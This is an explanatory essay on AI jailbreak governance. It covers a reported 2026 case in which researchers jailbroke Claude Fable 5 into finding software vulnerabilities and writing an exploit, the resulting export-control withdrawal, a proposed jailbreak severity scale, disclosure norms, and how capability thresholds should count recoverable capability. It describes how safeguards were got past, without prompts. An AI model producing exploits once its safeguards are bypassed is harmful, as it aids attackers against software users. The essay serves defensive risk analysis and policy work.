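New evidence can also change risk estimates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a human-caused outbreak after seeing the results of a randomized trial of AI help with laboratory work. Their forecasts also moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's answers.

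Agreement doesn't make a forecast right, though. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With protection against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of DNA orders, the figure fell to 0.4%. This suggests that safeguards could remove most of the added risk, but the experts were forecasting that effect, not measuring it. Most participants in the same study thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

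Choosing cautious inputs also has a drawback. If a developer doubles each of six inputs that it multiplies together, the estimate is 64 times higher. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations could amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies for no good reason. If the developer publishes its best guess for each input next to the cautious value, others can see how much of the final estimate comes from the safety margin.

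## Judging a single reported jailbreak: the Claude Fable 5 dispute

Even a developer with a careful risk estimate may have to decide within days what to do about one reported jailbreak. In June 2026, such a report led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 from all users for 19 days, although the company argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke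 to US officials, reportedly about the capabilities of frontier models in general.

On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department put both models under export controls, which restrict who can receive a technology. The order covered all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States, as Mowshowitz (2026) explained in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

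The government let Mythos 5 return first, on June 26. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the recipients as more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

### The government's reasons

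The administration has said little in public beyond citing national security and the possibility that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. When the order came, Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It is therefore unclear whether officials thought Amazon's technique was dangerous in itself or took it as a sign that worse ones would follow.

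The second explanation fits the government's actions better. The controls also covered Mythos 5, whose users already faced fewer safeguards and had little to gain from bypassing Fable's. The government then restored access to Mythos first, for organizations it had approved, which suggests that it cared mostly about who could use the underlying model. On this view, officials had enough reason to act once a safeguard restricting access to Mythos's abilities failed within days of launch, even without proof that the technique recovered much capability.

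Anthropic replied that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* supports this with a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST. The proof shows that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. It doesn't show how hard the remaining prompts are to find, so safeguards could still be very strong. But no developer could meet a requirement of zero jailbreaks, so a government has to decide how serious a jailbreak must be before it acts.

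### Weaker models and the same bugs

Anthropic argued mainly from the weak baseline. When it tested weaker models, many of them, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The misuse uplift on these particular bugs was therefore about zero.

The comparison is much weaker evidence about what else the technique could do. A task that every model can complete doesn't separate strong models from weak ones. If Haiku 4.5 can write the exploit, the exploit was easy, and Fable 5 would have written it whether the jailbreak recovered a little of its ability or all of it.

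A more informative test would use tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't. If Fable 5 still fails them under the jailbreak, the technique recovers little capability beyond what Opus 4.8 already has. If it does as well as Mythos 5, the technique is dangerous, even if the bugs in Amazon's report were ordinary. Anthropic has all three models and could run this test. It says the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but it published no scores on harder tasks.

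A short list of bugs can also miss the hard ones by chance. Suppose the report had contained ten vulnerabilities and weaker models found them all. If 5% of the vulnerabilities that the technique could uncover were beyond those models, a random ten would include none of the hard ones 60% of the time. An attacker who used the technique to find 200 vulnerabilities would still get about ten that the weaker models could not find. At 95% confidence, finding all ten would only rule out a hard share above 26%. The real list may not have been random either, since researchers who want to demonstrate a bypass have no reason to look for difficult bugs.

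How easily each model found the bugs also matters. If Fable 5 finds a flaw in half its attempts and a weaker model finds it in one of 50, both can find it, but an attacker using the weaker model has to check many more false alarms. Finding a known bug is also easier than discovering a new one if the tester points the model to the right file. Anthropic didn't publish success rates or say how much guidance each model received.

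Most of the models in the comparison are also closed, so their developers could start blocking the same work. If every developer used its rivals' closed models as the baseline, each could truthfully say that a jailbreak of its own model added nothing, and none would have a reason to fix it. The result for Kimi K2.7 is more useful because that model belongs to a family of open-weight models, which developers can't withdraw once people have downloaded them.

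On the public evidence, Anthropic still had the better argument about Amazon's technique, since nobody has pointed to a harmful task that the technique made possible for the first time. A pause of a few days to test the technique on harder tasks would have been easier to defend than an open-ended order.

### Which tasks the safeguards cover

Anthropic also argued that the technique had barely entered the area its safeguards protect. In a later post, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into four categories:

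- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power grids, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses include penetration testing and writing exploits. Fable 5 blocks them until Anthropic has better ways to verify who is asking.
- Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find.
- Benign uses include debugging and installing patches.

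Fable 5 also blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests as a "safety margin", so that a jailbreak has to unlock some harmless requests before it reaches dangerous ones. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only requests in this margin or somewhat ambiguous ones. Narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific harmful behavior, and universal jailbreaks are more serious. Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in the minor group, and FAR.AI found no universal one when it tested the model in July, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

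The vulnerabilities in Amazon's report fit the low-risk category if weaker models could find them. The exploit is harder to place because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk, with no exception for exploits that other models can write, yet it described what the technique unlocked as routine defensive work. Both descriptions are defensible, since security teams write exploits to prove that a flaw is real. But someone who judged the finding by category alone would have rated it as more serious than someone who judged it by uplift alone.

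The new classifier is also hard to justify by uplift alone. It gives programmers more false alarms during ordinary coding, and if the behavior it blocks was harmless, it prevents little damage directly.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic outlined a way to rate jailbreaks on June 30 and published a fuller draft within days. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below. A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes:

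| Axis | High score | Low score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused (4) | Existing tools can do the same (0) |
| Breadth of gain | The technique works on many targets and types of attack | It works on a single vulnerability (0) |
| Ease of weaponization | It works within a try or two and takes little skill with AI models | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
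| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find (full score) | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential (0) |

If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 and scoring stops. Otherwise the rater adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic can raise this level but not lower it. It might raise it if the jailbreak had produced a critical flaw in widely used software, if no quick fix existed, or if the jailbreak became more dangerous when combined with others.

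Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the risk by some factor, because adding points is then the same as multiplying risks. The special rule for zero fits this too, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing adds no risk no matter how many people have it.

In Anthropic's examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behavior across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and a database attack copied from common tutorials rates CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). Another example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in popular logging software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe before then, but it rates CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

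A hypothetical jailbreak shows how a rating can change. A tester finds a prompt that gets a closed model to uncover flaws in video software that top experts would need weeks to find. The prompt works once in 20 tries, and the tester reports it privately. Later, someone posts an improved version that works on the first try. A year after that, free models can find the same flaws.

| Axis | Private report | Public version | Free models catch up |
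| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | High, but less than 4 because an expert has to pick out the good answers | 4 | 0 |
| Breadth of gain | Low | Low | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | Low | High | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | Full score | Not scored |
| Result | A fairly low total, which Anthropic can override if one of the flaws is critical | A much higher total | CJS-0 |

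If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the capability gain is zero and Amazon's finding belongs in the last column, however easily other people could have used the technique. If the gain were 1 instead, a technique with the maximum score on the other axes would rank far up the scale. The next dispute of this kind may therefore depend on whether the gain is zero or slightly more, which a test on a few easy bugs can't settle. A developer that claims a gain of zero should publish results on tasks that weaker models fail.

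### Lessons from software vulnerabilities

The scale borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, considers the four axes a solid start but warns against repeating the mistakes made with CVSS. For years, US agencies had to fix flaws by deadlines based largely on CVSS scores, which don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. The newsletter cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. A later system predicts which flaws attackers will exploit in the next 30 days, and can reportedly reduce risk by the same amount with an eighth of the work.

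Anthropic's scale partly avoids this problem because it includes ease of weaponization and discoverability, which both affect whether anyone will use a jailbreak. Resilient Cyber also objects that the scale doesn't account for where the model is running. The same jailbreak is much worse in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. This omission is serious for a company that runs such an agent, but it matters less for the dispute over Fable 5, where the worry was that attackers would use their own accounts against targets elsewhere.

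0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 that rises with the number of vendors and models a technique affects. On Anthropic's scale, a technique that also unlocks rival models could score lower, because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. 0DIN's score is useful for deciding which technique the industry should fix first, while Anthropic's is useful for deciding whether one model adds to the danger.

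Resilient Cyber also objects that the companies behind the scale would be rating their own products. It would rather see the work move to an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that is developing a broader score for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, as is a representative of Anthropic.

### Who hears about a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale and want equivalents for other dangerous areas, but they worry about developers grading jailbreaks of their own models. Developers like to advertise how well their models resist attack, which gives them a reason to rate a jailbreak as minor. A published scale makes underrating harder to hide, though the developer still judges the capability gain. They propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A developer that overruled the expert would need approval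 from its leadership and would have to count the case in published statistics.

Keeping a jailbreak confidential also lowers its rating, through the discoverability score. The lower rating is fair as long as nobody else finds the jailbreak, but it gives developers another reason to keep people who report jailbreaks quiet. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept secrecy while a developer works on a fix. After that, they want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms, and they want exceptions to confidentiality for telling governments and other affected companies. Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 already lets researchers alert other developers, and lets them publish once they and Anthropic agree on the timing.

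Many researchers have no good way to report jailbreaks. Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability reporting programs they have. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted signs that it gave detailed help with a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and relies on feedback buttons and forms in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that these forms leave no room to describe a method, and that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's experience partly supports the second point, since the company trained a classifier against Amazon's technique in under three weeks.

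In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them and give every affected developer a limited time to fix the problem before publication. CERT/CC, a coordination center in the United States, has done this for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, though developers can still ignore them. A clearinghouse would have to protect its collection of working jailbreaks from theft. Had one existed in June, it could have tested Amazon's technique on harder tasks and given Anthropic and the government the same results.

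### Adoption since July

In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, had proposed a CVSS-style rating based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. The Forum's executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June that its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). The proposal could therefore reach OpenAI and Meta, which Anthropic hadn't named as partners, but it still comes from a group backed by the companies whose models it would rate.

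The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies also plan their own standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027. As of early December 2026, no government seems to have adopted either rating system, so officials still have no agreed level at which a jailbreak justifies restricting a model. They may have better evidence next time, because Anthropic has promised designated US agencies early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. That would let the agencies compare a jailbroken model with weaker ones before Anthropic releases it.

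## Whether capability thresholds should count recoverable capability

Jailbreak ratings apply to single attacks, while developers' safety policies set capability thresholds for whole models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published such a policy and includes these thresholds among the policies' common elements.

Thresholds are hard to apply to closed models, because the same model can be dangerous with its safeguards off and nearly useless to an attacker with them on. The developer has two things to decide:

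- whether the model has crossed the threshold
- whether its safeguards are good enough for release

Suppose a town requires a fence around every swimming pool deeper than one metre, and an inspector then checks whether children can climb over it. If the inspector measured only the water that a child could reach, a well-fenced pool would count as shallow, and the owner could take the fence down.

A developer that counts only the capability attackers can recover has the same problem. Its safeguards keep the model below the threshold, so its policy no longer requires those safeguards.

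### Four ways to count

| Rule | Has the model crossed the threshold? | Are its safeguards good enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full capability: count everything the helpful-only model can do | Yes, if the capability ceiling is above the threshold | The ceiling doesn't show this, so the developer needs another test |
| Ordinary users: count what the deployed product gives people who simply ask | Yes, if the refused score is above it | Yes, if the product refuses plain requests |
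| Attacker: count what someone with a stated budget can recover | Yes, if the attacked score is above it | Yes, if the attacked score is below it |
| Gain: count only what the model adds to what is already available | Yes, if the misuse uplift is above a limit | Yes, if the uplift is below the limit |

The full-capability rule is the simplest to apply, because the developer needs only a helpful-only model and a good set of tasks. The result stays valid when someone finds a jailbreak, steals the weights or borrows a vetted customer's account. It is also often close to what a successful attacker would get, since the strongest models lose little answer quality under the best jailbreaks, at least on short questions. But a model gets the same result whether it has excellent safeguards or none.

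The ordinary-user rule describes most use of a service, because nearly everyone accepts a refusal. It is probably the best of the four for harm that people cause by accident, such as by following bad medical advice. Anthropic in effect used this rule when it concluded that Fable 5.1 gave no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8. But thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks are mostly about people who won't accept a refusal.

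The attacker rule comes closest to measuring the risk from a service that is running normally. It also rewards developers for improving safeguards, because each improvement lowers the attacked score. The difficulty is choosing the attacker, since a developer that picks a weak enough one can get almost any model under the threshold.

The case for the gain rule is that refusing to do what a free model will do prevents little harm and takes a useful tool away from defenders. Anthropic relied on this argument when the US government forced it to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic also applied the rule when setting Fable 5's blocks, which are meant to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. The drawback is that the verdict on one company's model depends on what other companies have released.

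### Where the verdicts part

The model in the earlier invented example has a ceiling of 80 and a refused score of 5. An attacker with ten hours gets 20, one with 100 hours gets 60, and a free open-weight model scores 30. Suppose the threshold is 50, the gain rule has a limit of 20 points, and the developer's policy concerns attackers with ten hours.

Some months after launch, someone posts a jailbreak that lets anyone get the 60 points within an hour. Later, while that jailbreak still works, a new free model scores 58.

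| Rule | At launch | After the jailbreak becomes public | After the free model reaches 58 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full capability | 80, over | 80, over | 80, over |
| Ordinary users | 5, under | 5, under | 5, under |
| Attacker with ten hours | 20, under | 60, over | 60, over |
| Gain for the same attacker | −10, under | 30, over | 2, under |

At launch, only the full-capability rule puts the model over the threshold. If the policy concerned attackers with 100 hours, the attacker and gain rules would also put it over, even though the model and its safeguards would be the same.

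Once the jailbreak is public, a developer that uses the attacker rule finds out that its model needs stronger protection, but new classifiers and account checks can take months to build. The full-capability rule would have required the developer to build them before launch.

The free model then brings the gain back under the limit. Attackers can do more than they could at launch, whichever model they use, so the world is more dangerous, but withdrawing the closed model would now barely reduce that danger. The two rules give different results here because the attacker rule measures how much help is available from this model, while the gain rule measures how much difference the model makes.

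The developer can use different rules for the two decisions. The ceiling of 80 is a good reason to require strong protection before launch. The attacked scores then show how well the protection works, and the free model's score shows whether withholding the closed model would help.

### What the policies require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. Its first threshold covers AI systems "with the ability to significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons. This wording suggests the full-capability rule, but Anthropic doesn't commit to a particular test. It says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

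The policy is clearer about safeguards. For a model over this threshold, the developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the weights. Anthropic expects this argument to require a strong case that the safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". For novel weapons, the standard also covers attackers with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs. Anthropic's risk reports must also analyse "remaining absolute risk", the risk left after its safeguards.

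Anthropic therefore describes the attackers but not how many hours, queries or accounts they have. In the invented example, a "relatively small team" could be the attacker who gets 20 points or the one who gets 60.

These standards are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet them for known weapons but doesn't guarantee that it will. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic more firmly promises to keep at least its existing protections, whatever competitors do. These include classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". This is a useful minimum, but it is based on older safeguards instead of on what attackers can now do.

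Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a more concrete benchmark, the company's goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties combined. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had met this goal, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. An automated attacker is valuable because Anthropic can rerun it on every new version. But if bounties put off some of the most capable people, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect, matching the participants doesn't mean matching a well-funded attacker.

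OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) separates the two decisions more explicitly. OpenAI tests capability on a version of the model that almost never refuses. It doesn't deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", which it judges using threat models that account for its safeguards. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development.

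OpenAI followed this order when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical and then released it. It had also outlined stronger biology safeguards in June 2025, when its models were still approaching the High threshold. The weak point is the phrase "sufficiently minimized". The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said in August that it was rewriting the framework, which would be a chance to clarify the phrase.

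Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026) defines its capability levels for models without additional mitigations, so it also starts from full capability. Google DeepMind (2025) says its risk assessments end in "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". The company makes these determinations itself. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes version 3.1 as an improvement but says it still relies on "internal judgment with limited external accountability".

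The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on July 10, 2025, is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers define risk levels by what models can do, and may add other measures such as risk estimates. Evaluators should have suitable access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which includes jailbreaking. The code also calls for a safety margin that allows for uncertainty about how well safeguards work.

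The companies and the EU therefore mostly agree on what to measure for each decision. They don't specify how strong the evidence about safeguards has to be, and two developers could read "sufficiently" very differently. A developer could make its standard checkable by publishing the attacker budget and the highest score under attack that it would accept.

### One model under two names

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. They are one model with two sets of safeguards, one for everyone (Fable) and one for approved organizations (Mythos), and they show how the rules work in practice.

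Mythos and Fable get the same result under the full-capability rule because their weights are identical. The ordinary-user rule can put Mythos over a threshold and Fable under it, because Mythos gives approved researchers help that a Fable user would need a jailbreak to get. The result under the gain rule depends on whether Mythos 5.1, the previous version, counts as already available. It was available to approved organizations but not to most attackers, so counting it would make the new model look safer than it is.

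The attacker rule requires judging the two products together. An attacker who wants the model's full ability can jailbreak Fable or take over a Mythos customer's account, and will probably choose whichever is easier. If a jailbreak takes 200 hours and stealing an account takes 20, the relevant figure is 20 hours, and making Fable's classifiers twice as strong won't change it.

The risk therefore grows with the number of approved customers. If each organization had an independent 0.1% chance per year of losing control of its account, the chance of at least one loss that year would be about 10% among 100 organizations and 63% among 1,000. Monitoring may catch an intruder quickly, and Mythos has some safeguards of its own, but a test of Fable alone would not measure this risk.

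Anthropic judges whether Mythos crosses the threshold, then adds safeguards to make Fable. For the previous pair, it decided that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic training make a known weapon but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic held this judgment "with some uncertainty", and it released Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. This seems a sensible way to handle doubt about a threshold, because strong safeguards reduce the harm if the judgment is wrong.

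Anthropic reached the same decision about novel weapons for the 5.2 models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence from the system card. Experts used Mythos 5.2 on scenarios about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths. In the two groups, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

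Even though the experts used the less restricted version, the 15 days measures a gain, so it depends on what else the graders assumed people could use. Someone with Opus 5.5 would presumably need less time than someone with no AI model. Mowshowitz agrees that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, but asks what higher number would have crossed it. Without a pass mark set in advance, the choice of counting rule makes little difference, because the developer can still decide afterwards that the result wasn't high enough.

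The policy's table also has no threshold for cyberattacks, although cybersecurity is one of the two main areas in which Fable and Mythos differ. OpenAI's framework does have one, so two companies may reach different verdicts because they have different thresholds, not because they count recoverable capability differently or because one company's models are more dangerous.

Thresholds also do not settle every release decision. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30, three weeks after releasing the 5.2 models, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the pause, that the potential for misuse depends on "what safeguards its developers put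 in place, and how they test them".

### Credit for good safeguards

Critics of full counting can point out that it gives developers no credit for their work on safeguards. A company that spends a year making its model ten times harder to jailbreak has the same ceiling as before. If crossing the threshold meant that it couldn't release the model, that work would have been wasted.

This is a strong objection to banning models on capability alone, but not to a policy that requires better safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. In the invented example, safeguards that lower the 100-hour attacker's score from 60 to 20 could allow the release of a model that would otherwise be withheld, even though the ceiling stays at 80.

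In practice, people may not separate the two decisions. The US order of June 2026 covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, despite their different safeguards. Readers also can't tell from a headline calling a model "Critical" how much of the dangerous capability they could get.

Full counting also gives developers a reason to test badly. If the threshold were 70, a company could avoid a lot of expensive work by prompting the model weakly and measuring a ceiling of 65 instead of 80. Outside evaluators with a helpful-only model can reduce this problem, which is a good reason to give them the access the EU code recommends.

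A threshold also stops distinguishing between models once every new one crosses it. Developers then need a higher threshold, as Anthropic has for novel weapons, or must rely on the evidence about safeguards.

### Safeguards that fail overnight

The opposite objection is that any discount for safeguards could disappear in a day if someone posts a universal jailbreak or a faulty update switches off a classifier. The attacked score would then jump towards the ceiling.

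The developer of a closed model can respond just as quickly by restricting access, though attackers keep any help they have already received. A release decision should therefore account for periods when safeguards are broken.

The earlier risk example makes it possible to estimate how much time. With its safeguards holding, the closed model caused $24 million a year in extra harm, and with a public jailbreak it caused $102 million. If the developer accepts at most $30 million, and harm builds up at a steady rate, the share of the year in which a public jailbreak can work is

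(30 − 24) / (102 − 24) = 7.7%, or about 28 days

Two public jailbreaks a year would use up this allowance if each took two weeks to find and fix. A developer that usually needs a month to find and fix each one should treat its safeguards as too weak, even if its red team takes 100 hours to break them. The calculation understates the risk from attacks that do most of their damage in the first few days.

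A safety case that reports an attacked score should also report the ceiling, which shows the most refused capability that users could recover before a repair.

### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its refusals and run it without classifiers or account monitoring. Jailbreak tests don't apply to this person, so the best estimate of what they can do is the ceiling.

It doesn't follow that safeguards on the service are worthless, since most attackers can't steal the weights. The developer has to add a separate estimate of theft. In the risk example, full access for everyone caused $170 million a year in extra harm. If there were a 10% chance that a thief stole and published the weights at the start of the year, the expected harm would be

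0.9 × $24 million + 0.1 × $170 million = $38.6 million

The developer would have to keep the chance of such a leak under about 4% to stay below $30 million, even if nobody ever published a jailbreak. A leak is also harder to recover from than a jailbreak, because the developer can't patch the copies. The extra harm continues until free models match the stolen one.

Anthropic recognises this by requiring the argument about catastrophic harm to cover theft of the model's weights as well as use of the product. For known weapons, though, the policy expects only precautions against "opportunistic theft", on the view that individuals and small teams are the main threat. A more skilled thief could still publish the weights, which would make them available to those individuals and teams. For novel weapons, the recommended security is much stronger, roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the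 think tank RAND.

### A baseline that moves

The gain rule has a problem that builds up over several releases. Suppose that the best closed models improve by g points a month, on a scale with no maximum, and that free open-weight models reach the same level L months later. The gain from the newest closed model is then

gain = g × L

If closed and free models both improve by five points a month and free models lag by six months, the measured gain from a closed model is always 30 points. With a limit of 40, every release passes, even though both kinds of model become 120 points more capable over two years.

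Under this rule, faster progress by free models can even make each release look safer. If the lag shrinks to three months, the gain halves to 15 points, although dangerous abilities now reach everyone sooner.

Supporters of the gain rule can reply that each verdict is still correct, because withholding a single model does little good if a free one will match it in a few months. Safeguards on a closed model can achieve at most a delay of about L months, which defenders can use to fix vulnerabilities or otherwise prepare. This reasoning fairly describes one developer's choice, but governments or developers acting together can't use it to judge whether the total risk is acceptable. The baseline also depends partly on the release, because people can train open-weight models on a closed model's answers, as Kaunismaa and colleagues did.

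The obvious remedy is to fix the baseline at a date. Anthropic does this for novel weapons by comparing its model with a world that has "only [...] the best AI models as of 2023". In the calculation above, if the baseline stayed at the free model available today, the gain would rise from 30 points now to 42.5 after two and a half months, which is over the limit. But a fixed baseline can't show whether withholding a model would still make a difference, so developers also need a current baseline.

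The current baseline suits quick decisions about a particular jailbreak, such as the one Anthropic faced over Amazon's technique. It makes much less sense for capability thresholds, which would then rise every time a free model improved.

Developers can also loosen blocks. By September 2026, Anthropic was letting everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, a use it had partly blocked on Fable 5. Anthropic believes that finding flaws helps defenders more than attackers, so this isn't necessarily drift. But a developer that relaxes a block should state whether it did so because it has revised its view of the danger or because other models can now do the same thing.

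The companies can also loosen their own policies. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a provision in OpenAI's framework that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 (February 2026) because it thinks that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

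Anthropic's rules let outsiders see when a release depends on a comparison with models already available. If the comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company has to publish an analysis of its competitors, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, have to approve the risk report. Anthropic also has to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to what others have released. The rules still allow the baseline for the comparison to move.
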